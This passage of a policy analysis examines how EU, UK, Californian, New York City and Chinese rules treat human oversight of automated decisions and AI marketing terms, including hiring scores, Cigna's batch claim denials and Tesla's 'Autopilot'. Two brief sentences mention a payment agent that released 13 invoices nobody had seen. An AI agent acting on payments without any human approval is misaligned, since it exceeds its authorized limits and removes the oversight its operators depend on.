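The score was therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges also worried about circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

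Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The judges set no percentage for refusals, and a bank that refused only half of its low-scoring applicants might get a different result.

The hiring score would probably count as a decision too, because the recruiter rarely departs from it. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 covers. But the judgment concerned a score that one company sold to another. If the employer had built the software itself, a court would have to consider more directly whether the recruiter had a real part in the decision.

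The 97 percent figure wouldn't by itself show that the recruiter relies on the score, since she could read every application and still usually agree with the software. The applications she never opened are much better evidence.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new rule, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The rule came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

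LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths on human review, says that review must be "more than a token gesture" and should be timely and competent. The recruiter's work would be unlikely to meet that standard. She can overrule the software, but she exercises no judgment when she rejects someone without opening the application.

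The same section of the Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that wording, nominal oversight such as the recruiter's unused power would be enough to stop a decision from counting as entirely automated.

Companies in Britain now have less to gain from exaggerating the human role in decisions. Erskine-Fox describes the change in the law as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An employer may let software reject applicants without human involvement, provided that it tells them, lets them respond and contest the decision, and gives them access to a person. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Public Law Project's *Written evidence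 for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the change took away an existing right for every decision that doesn't use such data. Companies still have some incentive to claim human involvement because the safeguards cost money.

The meaning of "meaningful" may also change. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or don't count as meaningful. They could use this power to rule out or accept approvals given in seconds. On 31 March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on its own guidance.

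### How California narrowed its definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency went through three definitions of "automated decisionmaking technology", each narrower than the last. According to National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*, the agency proposed in 2023 to include any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part". It then limited the definition to systems that replaced human decisions or substantially facilitated them, which meant being a "key factor" in the person's decision.

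The final version covers only technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replace[s]" it. As Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* explains, that means using the output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a person's involvement to count, he or she must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
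- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The recruiter has the authority and may have had the training, but she fails the middle requirement whenever she rejects someone on the score alone, so her employer would be covered. If she studied every application, her employer would not be covered, even if the score remained the most important influence on her. The "key factor" draft would have covered the employer in both cases.

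National Law Review tells businesses that sufficient human involvement lets them use these technologies and "avoid the burdensome compliance activities". That is a correct reading of the rule, and the advice could lead some employers to improve their reviews. It could equally lead them to write a policy requiring careful review and never check whether anyone follows it, since applicants cannot see which applications the recruiter opened.

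The agency was less willing to base the rules' coverage on what a system is called. After it removed the term "AI" from the rules, one commenter feared that companies would avoid them by claiming their algorithms were AI. CPPA officials replied that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition, including AI. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* reports that the agency's board and the state's Office of Administrative Law have approved the final rules. As adopted, they gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

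### The EU AI Act and "preparatory" tasks

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's purpose matters more than its autonomy. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses on a fixed list, which includes recruiting and selecting people for jobs. Providers may still sell these systems but must meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The Commission reasons that a person's involvement doesn't change what a system is for. The provider of a high-risk system must arrange human oversight, so that oversight can't also be the reason the system isn't high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) likewise says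 in a heading that "There is NO human-in-the-loop exemption".

There is, however, an exemption for systems on the list that pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(3), the provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions, which the Commission wants to interpret narrowly, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The hiring score does badly on them:

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Does the hiring score meet it? |
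|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into set categories | No, because it judges how suitable people are |
| It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete | No, because the score comes before the recruiter's assessment |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing human assessment | No, because the score influences the recruiter |
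| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | This is the vendor's best argument, but the score largely settles the result |

Even a good argument that a system only does preparatory work would fail if the system profiles people, because such a system is always high-risk. A lawyer quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* said this "matters enormously for HR systems". Predicting how well an applicant would do the job is clearly profiling.

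Under the draft, a provider cannot obtain the exemption "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement, though the type of involvement can still serve as evidence that a task is narrow or preparatory. The vendor also could not obtain it by splitting its product into one agent that summarizes applications and another that ranks them, and calling each one preparatory, because the Commission would assess linked agents as a single system if together they served a high-risk purpose.

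Descriptions matter in two other ways. Providers themselves declare that the exemption applies, as the law firm Freshfields notes. They also define the system's intended purpose, so a system whose stated purpose includes none of the listed uses is not high-risk under this part of the Act. Calling the hiring score a "copilot" would not change its classification, but a vendor might avoid the high-risk category by selling the same software as a general tool for ranking documents, at least until someone examined how the vendor marketed it to recruiters.

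None of this has had much practical effect yet. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that key compliance deadlines have moved back by up to two years. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, says most global companies must comply by December 2027 and complains that nobody has specified who the human overseer is supposed to be.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has the most revealing record, because it has been in effect since 2023 and both researchers and auditors have examined it. It applies to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The word "assist" makes the law sound much broader than one that covers only "solely automated" decisions.

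The city's rule narrowed it considerably. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool counts only if the employer uses its score, ranking or other simplified output in one of three ways:

- relying on it alone, with no other factors;
- giving it more weight than any other criterion;
- using it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

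Both early screening and the final choice count. The hiring score would therefore be covered, since the recruiter gives it more weight than any other factor.

An employer could avoid that result without changing the software, for example by giving the score 40 percent of the weight, a work test 40 percent and experience 20 percent. The score would then no longer outweigh every other criterion, so the law would not cover the tool unless the employer used it to overrule the other factors. Moving one percentage point from the work test to the score would bring the tool back under the law. An outsider could not tell which weights the recruiter had in mind.

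A covered employer must tell applicants about the tool and publish an independent audit of it every year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, and for combinations of them:

Impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

In New York City's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent), which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), but other laws against discrimination still apply.

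### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) measured how many employers obeyed. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer:

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
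| Without such jobs at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The researchers drew their sample from a pool that included employers already known to have posted audits, so the true rate among similar employers may have been lower than 5 percent. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices sent only to applicants.

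The researchers declined to call the remaining employers non-compliant. An employer without an audit might have no such tool, be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have decided that its tool wasn't covered. They called this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether it is breaking the law.

Employers' answers to the researchers suggest that self-classification mattered. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up inquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. Others assured applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law. Of this evidence, those assurances come closest to using a soothing label in place of a legal argument, but the researchers couldn't check how the employers used their software.

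Employers also had other reasons not to publish their audits. A bad impact ratio could attract a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the law's maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day. Of the 386 ratios the researchers found, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Low publication rates therefore don't show how many employers used a claim of human control to avoid publishing.

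Lawyers and critics describe the loophole differently. The law firm Fisher Phillips says in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers can properly treat themselves as outside the law if human managers play the predominant role, and that proposed state bills would end this. The journalist Hilke Schellmann described the loophole more loosely in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), saying that companies need not comply if they can claim "some human involvement". Her description may fit how employers behave, but it overstates what the rule allows.

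Illinois, by contrast, has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A rule about discriminatory results gives an employer less reason to argue over how much the recruiter decided.

### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

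The city depended mainly on complaints and received very few. Its telephone system may be part of the reason, since 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Job seekers also can't easily complain about hiring software if they don't know it is being used.

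The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to look for violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

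This is strong evidence of weak enforcement, but little evidence of how labels affect classification. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so an employer that decided its "hiring copilot" wasn't covered would not have been among them. The potential violations concerned matters such as audit quality and auditor independence, not whether a human or the software made the decision.

### Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds per claim

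Sometimes an organization has promised a professional's judgement and can offer a signature as proof that it was given. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to identify claims in which the reason for a treatment wasn't on its approved list. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

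Cigna disputed the account, saying that PXDX was a simple code-matching tool and not AI, that it helped pay doctors faster, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The last point is fair, but a patient whose claim is denied after treatment may receive the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, arguing that their insurance plans had promised a decision by a medical director and that an algorithm had in effect made it. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed. The ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done, but it shows that a signature may not settle who made a decision when the other side has evidence of how quickly people signed. That evidence came from reporters, and patients could not have worked it out from their refusal letters.

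### What a new name would change

The hiring example can show a change of name separately from a change in the work. In the first column below, the vendor only changes the product's label from "hiring copilot" to "decision support". In the second, the recruiter starts reading every application and forming her own view before she looks at the score.

| Law | Only the name changes | The recruiter really decides |
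|---|---|---|
| EU data protection, Article 22 | Probably still covered | Probably outside, unless the score still settles most cases |
| UK data protection | Probably still covered | Probably outside |
| California | Still covered | Outside, if she also understands the score and can overrule it |
| EU AI Act | Still high-risk | Still high-risk |
| New York City | Still covered, though the employer classifies itself | Outside, if the score neither outweighs every other factor nor overrules them |

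As written, none of these laws makes classification depend on a system's name. Labels could more plausibly change legal outcomes in practice, where an organization often classifies its own system and nobody checks the description against its records. New York City's experience shows that employers had an opportunity to let a label influence their classification, but not how often they did so or whether they would have classified themselves differently if the vendor had used a franker name.

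These laws mainly concern decisions about people, and the Commission's draft leaves out systems that assess only companies. They don't single out the most autonomous systems. A hiring score that can't act on its own triggers most of these tests, but the payment agent that released 13 invoices nobody had looked at would probably trigger none.

### Are officials themselves misled?

There appears to be no direct evidence on whether labels affect how regulators and courts classify a system. No published experiment seems to have compared how regulators or judges classify the same system under different names, and no survey seems to have compared what officials think "copilot" or "human in the loop" means with the systems they supervise.

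The indirect evidence is mixed. The policies that Green collected are consistent with the idea that promises of oversight reassure officials, though they don't prove it. The data protection commissioner for Hesse rejected OQ's complaint because nobody had established that SCHUFA was breaking the German rules on scoring. This was a legal judgement, so it isn't evidence that SCHUFA's description of itself had misled anyone.

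Such descriptions have not misled other officials. The judges in SCHUFA warned about circumvention, the European Commission refused to let a human reviewer change a system's classification, and California's regulator refused to treat "AI" as a way to avoid regulation. California also narrowed its definition after publishing two broader drafts, so its officials presumably knew what they were excluding.

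But the people in these examples were writing rules or deciding a major case, with months to think and lawyers arguing on both sides. A mild label would be most likely to mislead an inspector who has many files to review and may have only the employer's description to go on. An experiment could give inspectors files on the hiring score that differ only in the label, with half calling it a "copilot" and half an "automated screening system", and record whether the inspectors asked how many applications the recruiter had opened.

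## Do rules on wording and disclosure correct mistaken beliefs?

A government that thinks people misjudge AI systems can forbid misleading wording or require organizations to tell people how the system is used. So far, wording rules mostly cover cars, while disclosure rules mostly cover decisions about people, such as loans and benefits. It is fairly easy to check whether companies have changed their wording, but much harder to tell whether that has changed anyone's beliefs.

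### California and "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers, so it can punish misleading advertising by suspending a licence. In November 2023 it accused Tesla of advertising driver assistance as if it were close to autonomous driving. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that, from May 2021, Tesla's marketing used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" alongside a statement that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then or when the DMV announced its decision.

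An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025, found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would apply.

The California DMV announced on 17 February 2026, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

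Tesla has nevertheless asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The DMV's published reasoning compares Tesla's words with what the cars could do, not with what buyers believed, so it does not answer Tesla's objection that nobody proved any confusion. The 2018 telephone survey in which "Autopilot" drew the most "safe" answers shows that evidence of what people believe can be gathered, although it surveyed drivers in general, not Tesla's customers.

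Buyers who sued Tesla themselves have faced a different problem of proof. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on 16 October a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware, a reason unrelated to whether the statement was true. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

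The DMV changed Tesla's wording in about two months without having to establish who had read which claims. No survey seems to have compared drivers' views before and after, so it is unknown whether the change affected their beliefs. Existing owners learned the old name years ago, and the new one, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", keeps the claim and adds the correction in brackets. In the AAA-sponsored road experiment, accurate statements of a system's limits did not undo the impression given by the rest of the presentation.

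### Eight reserved terms in Britain

Britain has chosen to reserve certain words in advance. Under regulations that the government laid before Parliament on 7 July 2026, businesses may use eight terms to market a vehicle to road users only if the government has authorized or listed it as able to drive itself safely and legally. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) expects them to take effect on 7 January 2027. They fall into two groups:

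- "automated" and "autonomous", when they describe the whole vehicle or its overall driving ability;
- "automated driving", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving", without that qualification.

The rules also cover grammatical variants of restricted terms. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains that a carmaker may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", as long as the description does not suggest that the car drives itself.

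The list doesn't include "Autopilot", but it does include a term used in "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The law makes no exception for adding "Supervised" in brackets, so a name that satisfied California's regulator could be an offence in Britain if the car isn't authorized.

A list of reserved words is easy to get around, so the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it a separate offence for a business to make any communication likely to confuse road users about whether an unauthorized vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally". The communication doesn't have to use a reserved word, so a film of a driver asleep at the wheel or the name "Autopilot" might be enough. The business can't defend itself by proving how well its car drives, because the Act treats every unauthorized vehicle as incapable of travelling that way. It can escape conviction by proving that it took all reasonable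 precautions to prevent the confusion.

Both offences carry up to two years in prison, a fine or both, and directors can be guilty if they consented to the offence or neglected their duties. Morgan Lewis says the same advertisement may also break general consumer law, which lets the Competition and Markets Authority impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of global turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater, without going to court first.

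The transport department's argument for the rules is partly commercial. According to Pinsent Masons' *Car makers face ‘self-driving’ marketing restrictions in Britain*, the department told the industry that overselling driver assistance "undermines trust in both ADAS and AVs" (driver assistance and self-driving vehicles). It also expects the rules to reduce misunderstanding and over-reliance. CCAV's *Automated vehicles* (2025), the government's page on its consultation, reports strong support for protecting the terms. That support is a good reason to think the rules will be popular, but it doesn't show how many drivers the terms have misled, and the people who answer a consultation on vehicle marketing are not a sample of drivers.

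### From banned words to banned scenes in China

China acted earlier and less formally. In April 2025 its industry ministry met nearly 60 carmaker representatives and told them to stop using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, according to a transcript described in Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). In its vaguer public account, as summarized in SMM's *MIIT* (2025), the ministry told companies to avoid exaggerated advertising, make clear what their systems can and cannot do, and fulfil their duty to inform.

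The companies had a strong incentive to exaggerate. Two months earlier, BYD had launched at least 21 models with free "smart driving" features during a price war, and rivals had followed.

Later Chinese proposals cover more than particular words. A draft from August 2025 would forbid companies to imply that assisted driving can be treated as autonomous driving (IT Home, *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other departments*, 2025). In October 2026, four authorities told more than 30 carmakers not to promote functions "using scenarios that violate road traffic regulations" (Global Times, *Four Chinese authorities urge over 30 major automakers to strengthen testing*, 2026). A draft notice published that month would also require carmakers to ensure that consumers correctly understand the functions (每日经济新闻, *多部门：汽车生产企业不得作虚假、夸大或引人误解的宣传*, 2026).

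Covering scenes as well as names is sensible, because in the Maryland experiment, a ban on the name "AutonoDrive" alone would have left the smiling, hands-free driver in the booklet. A duty to ensure that customers understand is even more ambitious, because a company could be confident of meeting it only by asking them what they think the car does.

From 1 January 2027, a mandatory Chinese standard for driver assistance will also regulate what buyers learn after the advertisement. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the standard covers user instructions, training and the design of the controls and displays. About 70 percent of new passenger cars in China now have such systems, so even a small improvement in understanding would affect many drivers.

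### No matching rule for "copilot"

All of these rules are about overstatement. Under the British Act, a company that sold an authorized self-driving car as a mere "driving assistant" would commit neither offence. That is reasonable for cars, but lawmakers would create a serious gap if they copied this approach for office agents, because people who underestimate an agent's autonomy may leave it unsupervised.

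General deception law can apply whether a company overstates or understates an AI's autonomy, at least when the statement is false and not merely slanted. For example, a company would be giving false information if it told customers that a person reviews every payment when nobody does. But many buyers of AI agents are businesses, which would have to rely on contract law or other rules instead of Britain's consumer law.

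Colorado's privacy rules come closer to dealing with understatement, though they don't ban any words. They divide automated processing into three kinds, which Manatt lists as "solely automated", "human reviewed" and "human involved". A decision is "human involved" only if a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has authority to change the result. If someone looks at the output but doesn't meet that standard, the decision is "human reviewed". Colorado therefore has an official name for something very like nominal oversight, and a business whose staff approve decisions without meaningfully considering them can't classify those decisions as "human involved".

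The other rule, in the EU's AI Act, requires a provider that relies on the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks to register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but legislators kept it in a simplified form, according to the law firm Cooley. The vendor of a "hiring copilot" that claimed the exemption would therefore have to put its claim on record, where a regulator or competitor could question it.

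A direct rule against understating autonomy could reserve "human in the loop" for systems in which a person must approve each payment, deletion or other consequential action. Microsoft's Payables Agent would qualify for its handling of invoices, but the Payouts agent that released 13 payments that nobody had seen would not. The rule would prevent some false impressions but would do nothing about people who approve without reading. Companies could also switch to an unreserved phrase such as "human-guided", so a British-style confusion offence would probably be more useful than a list of reserved terms.

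### What organizations must tell people about automated decisions

Disclosure rules leave organizations free to choose their words but require them to supply some facts. The main duties differ in who receives the information and when:

| Rule | Who receives the information | When | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The person the decision is about | When the organization collects the data, or usually within a month if the data come from elsewhere, and again on request | That automated decisions take place, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the likely consequences |
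| EU AI Act | A person subject to a decision in which a listed high-risk system is used | A notice of use, plus an explanation on request after certain harmful decisions | That the system is in use, its role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| California's privacy rules | A consumer | Before the business uses the technology | Its purpose, how it works, and the rights to opt out and to ask for more information |
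| UK algorithm register | Anyone who looks it up | While the public body is piloting or using the tool | What the tool is for, how it feeds into decisions and what staff do |

A dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month led the EU's highest court to decide how much detail "meaningful information" requires. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither explained the logic of the assessment nor properly justified withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the EU court what the company had to do.

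In February 2025 the judges ruled that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that it may be appropriate to tell people how different data would have changed the result. The customer might learn, for example, that one fewer late payment would have been enough. Handing over the algorithm does not count as an explanation, because few people could understand it.

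A company also can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This gives the customer a fair chance of a useful explanation. But the judges described a duty to explain automated decisions, so a company that can plausibly claim that a person decided has an argument for refusing.

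The AI Act's duties also cover systems that only assist a human decision. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date applied to systems authorities were already using, so a new benefits system may well have to comply by December 2027.

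Some transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, including one to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. A customer who knows that software wrote a reply still doesn't know whether an employee approved it.

California's rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, although businesses have another year to comply with the part on automated decisions. An early draft, in a copy published by Law360, would have made businesses explain how they use the output, "including the role of any human involvement". The final rules apply only when there is no human involvement, as the rules define it. A business whose staff actually review decisions therefore owes consumers no notice. A business that wrongly believes its staff do this would also give no notice, at least until somebody checks.

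The UK's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, requires central government departments, and many of the public bodies they sponsor, to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The template covers how often staff use the tool, what decisions people make and how they can review its output, so of the four, it comes closest to requiring a description of the oversight. But to read that description, a person whose claim has been refused has to know that the register exists and find the right record.

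### Do people publish, read and understand notices?

Getting organizations to publish the required disclosures has itself been difficult. Researchers found few of the audits and notices that New York City requires for hiring tools. In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the government's register held only 33 records in January 2025, nearly a year after the government announced that departments must use it. More have appeared since. Nobody outside these organizations knows how many tools they use, so we can't tell from these counts how many documents are missing.

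Most of the evidence on whether people read disclosures comes from contracts and privacy policies. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. Nearly all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child.

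These results probably apply fairly well to notices given before a decision, such as California's. They are a poor guide to how people respond to a letter saying they have just lost a benefit, because the letter is short and they have a strong reason to read it. Timing may therefore matter as much as content, which favours the EU approach of letting people request an explanation after a decision.

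People can also misunderstand a disclosure they have read, as the Maryland drivers' mistakes showed. An applicant could read and remember the sentence "a member of staff reviews all decisions" and still wrongly assume that someone examines the file carefully.

### Two notices for one refused benefit

Suppose a public agency uses software to assess benefit claims. Between July and September, the software recommended refusing 4,000 claims, and each time a member of staff clicked "approve" or changed the result. Staff opened the claimant's documents in 600 of these cases and typically spent 50 seconds on them. They changed 12 results, all in cases where they had opened the documents. A claimant whose documents nobody opened could receive either of these letters.

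The short notice:

> We have refused your claim because our records show that your savings are above the €10,000 limit. We used software to help assess your claim, with a human in the loop. You can appeal within one month.

The detailed notice:

> We have refused your claim because our records show that your savings are above the €10,000 limit. Software recommended this result, and a member of staff approved it without opening your documents. From July to September, staff opened the documents in 15 percent of the cases where the software recommended refusal. They typically spent 50 seconds on them and changed 2 percent of the results in those cases. You can appeal within one month.

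Both letters are true. The detailed one is only 36 words longer, and it tells the claimant that an appeal could be the first time anyone looks at the bank statement she sent in. If the software misread that statement, she has a good reason to appeal. The short notice might lead her to think someone had already checked her statement.

If the cases that staff opened were typical, staff would also have changed about 2 percent of the 3,400 they did not open, so a rough estimate of the harm is 68 refusals. The number would be lower if staff chose to open the most doubtful cases.

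The figures don't show how good the reviews are. A change rate of 2 percent would be excellent if the software were wrong in 2 percent of cases and staff caught every mistake. If it were wrong in 20 percent of cases, there would have been 120 mistakes among the 600 opened cases, and staff would have corrected only a tenth of them. To tell these situations apart, the agency would need experienced staff to reassess a random sample of claims without seeing the software's recommendation. The result would be worth adding to the letter.

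The detailed notice has other drawbacks. Some claimants may find the percentages confusing, and the one sentence about the claimant's own documents is probably more useful than all of them. An agency could also improve its figures without improving its decisions, for instance by making staff keep each file open for three minutes. No published experiment seems to have compared notices like these, so it is a guess that the detailed one would help claimants form more accurate beliefs or choose better when to appeal.

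### Which duties would require the detailed notice?

None of the rules described here would clearly require the agency to send all of the figures:

| Rule | What the agency would owe the claimant |
|---|---|
| EU data protection law, if the refusal counts as automated | An explanation of the procedure actually applied and of how the agency used her data. The short notice would not be enough, but the law doesn't expressly call for review rates or times. |
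| EU data protection law, if a person really decided | General information about the use of her data, but no right under these provisions to an explanation of the software's logic |
| EU AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply | A notice that the agency uses the system and, on request, an explanation of its role. The short notice might satisfy the duty to give notice. |
| UK algorithm register | Nothing in the letter. The public record would describe the human review in general terms. |
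| California and Colorado privacy rules | Nothing, because they don't apply to government agencies |

The claimant's best argument comes from the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. If the agency must describe the procedure "actually applied", a letter that mentions a human in the loop but not the unopened documents leaves out an important part of it. A court could well agree, but it would be a bigger step to hold that she is also entitled to know what happened in the other 3,999 cases.

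Under EU data protection law, though, her right to a full explanation depends on whether a person really decided her claim, and she can't judge that without the facts in the detailed notice. Someone who receives the short notice has little reason to suspect she has this right. A data protection authority is in a better position to judge, because it can demand the agency's records and compare the number of approvals with the number of files opened.

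That comparison is possible only if the agency keeps such records. Many systems log who approved a decision and when, but those entries don't show whether the person opened the supporting documents. A rule requiring agencies to record this would be less visible than a ban on the phrase "human in the loop", but without those records even an honest agency could not write the detailed notice.
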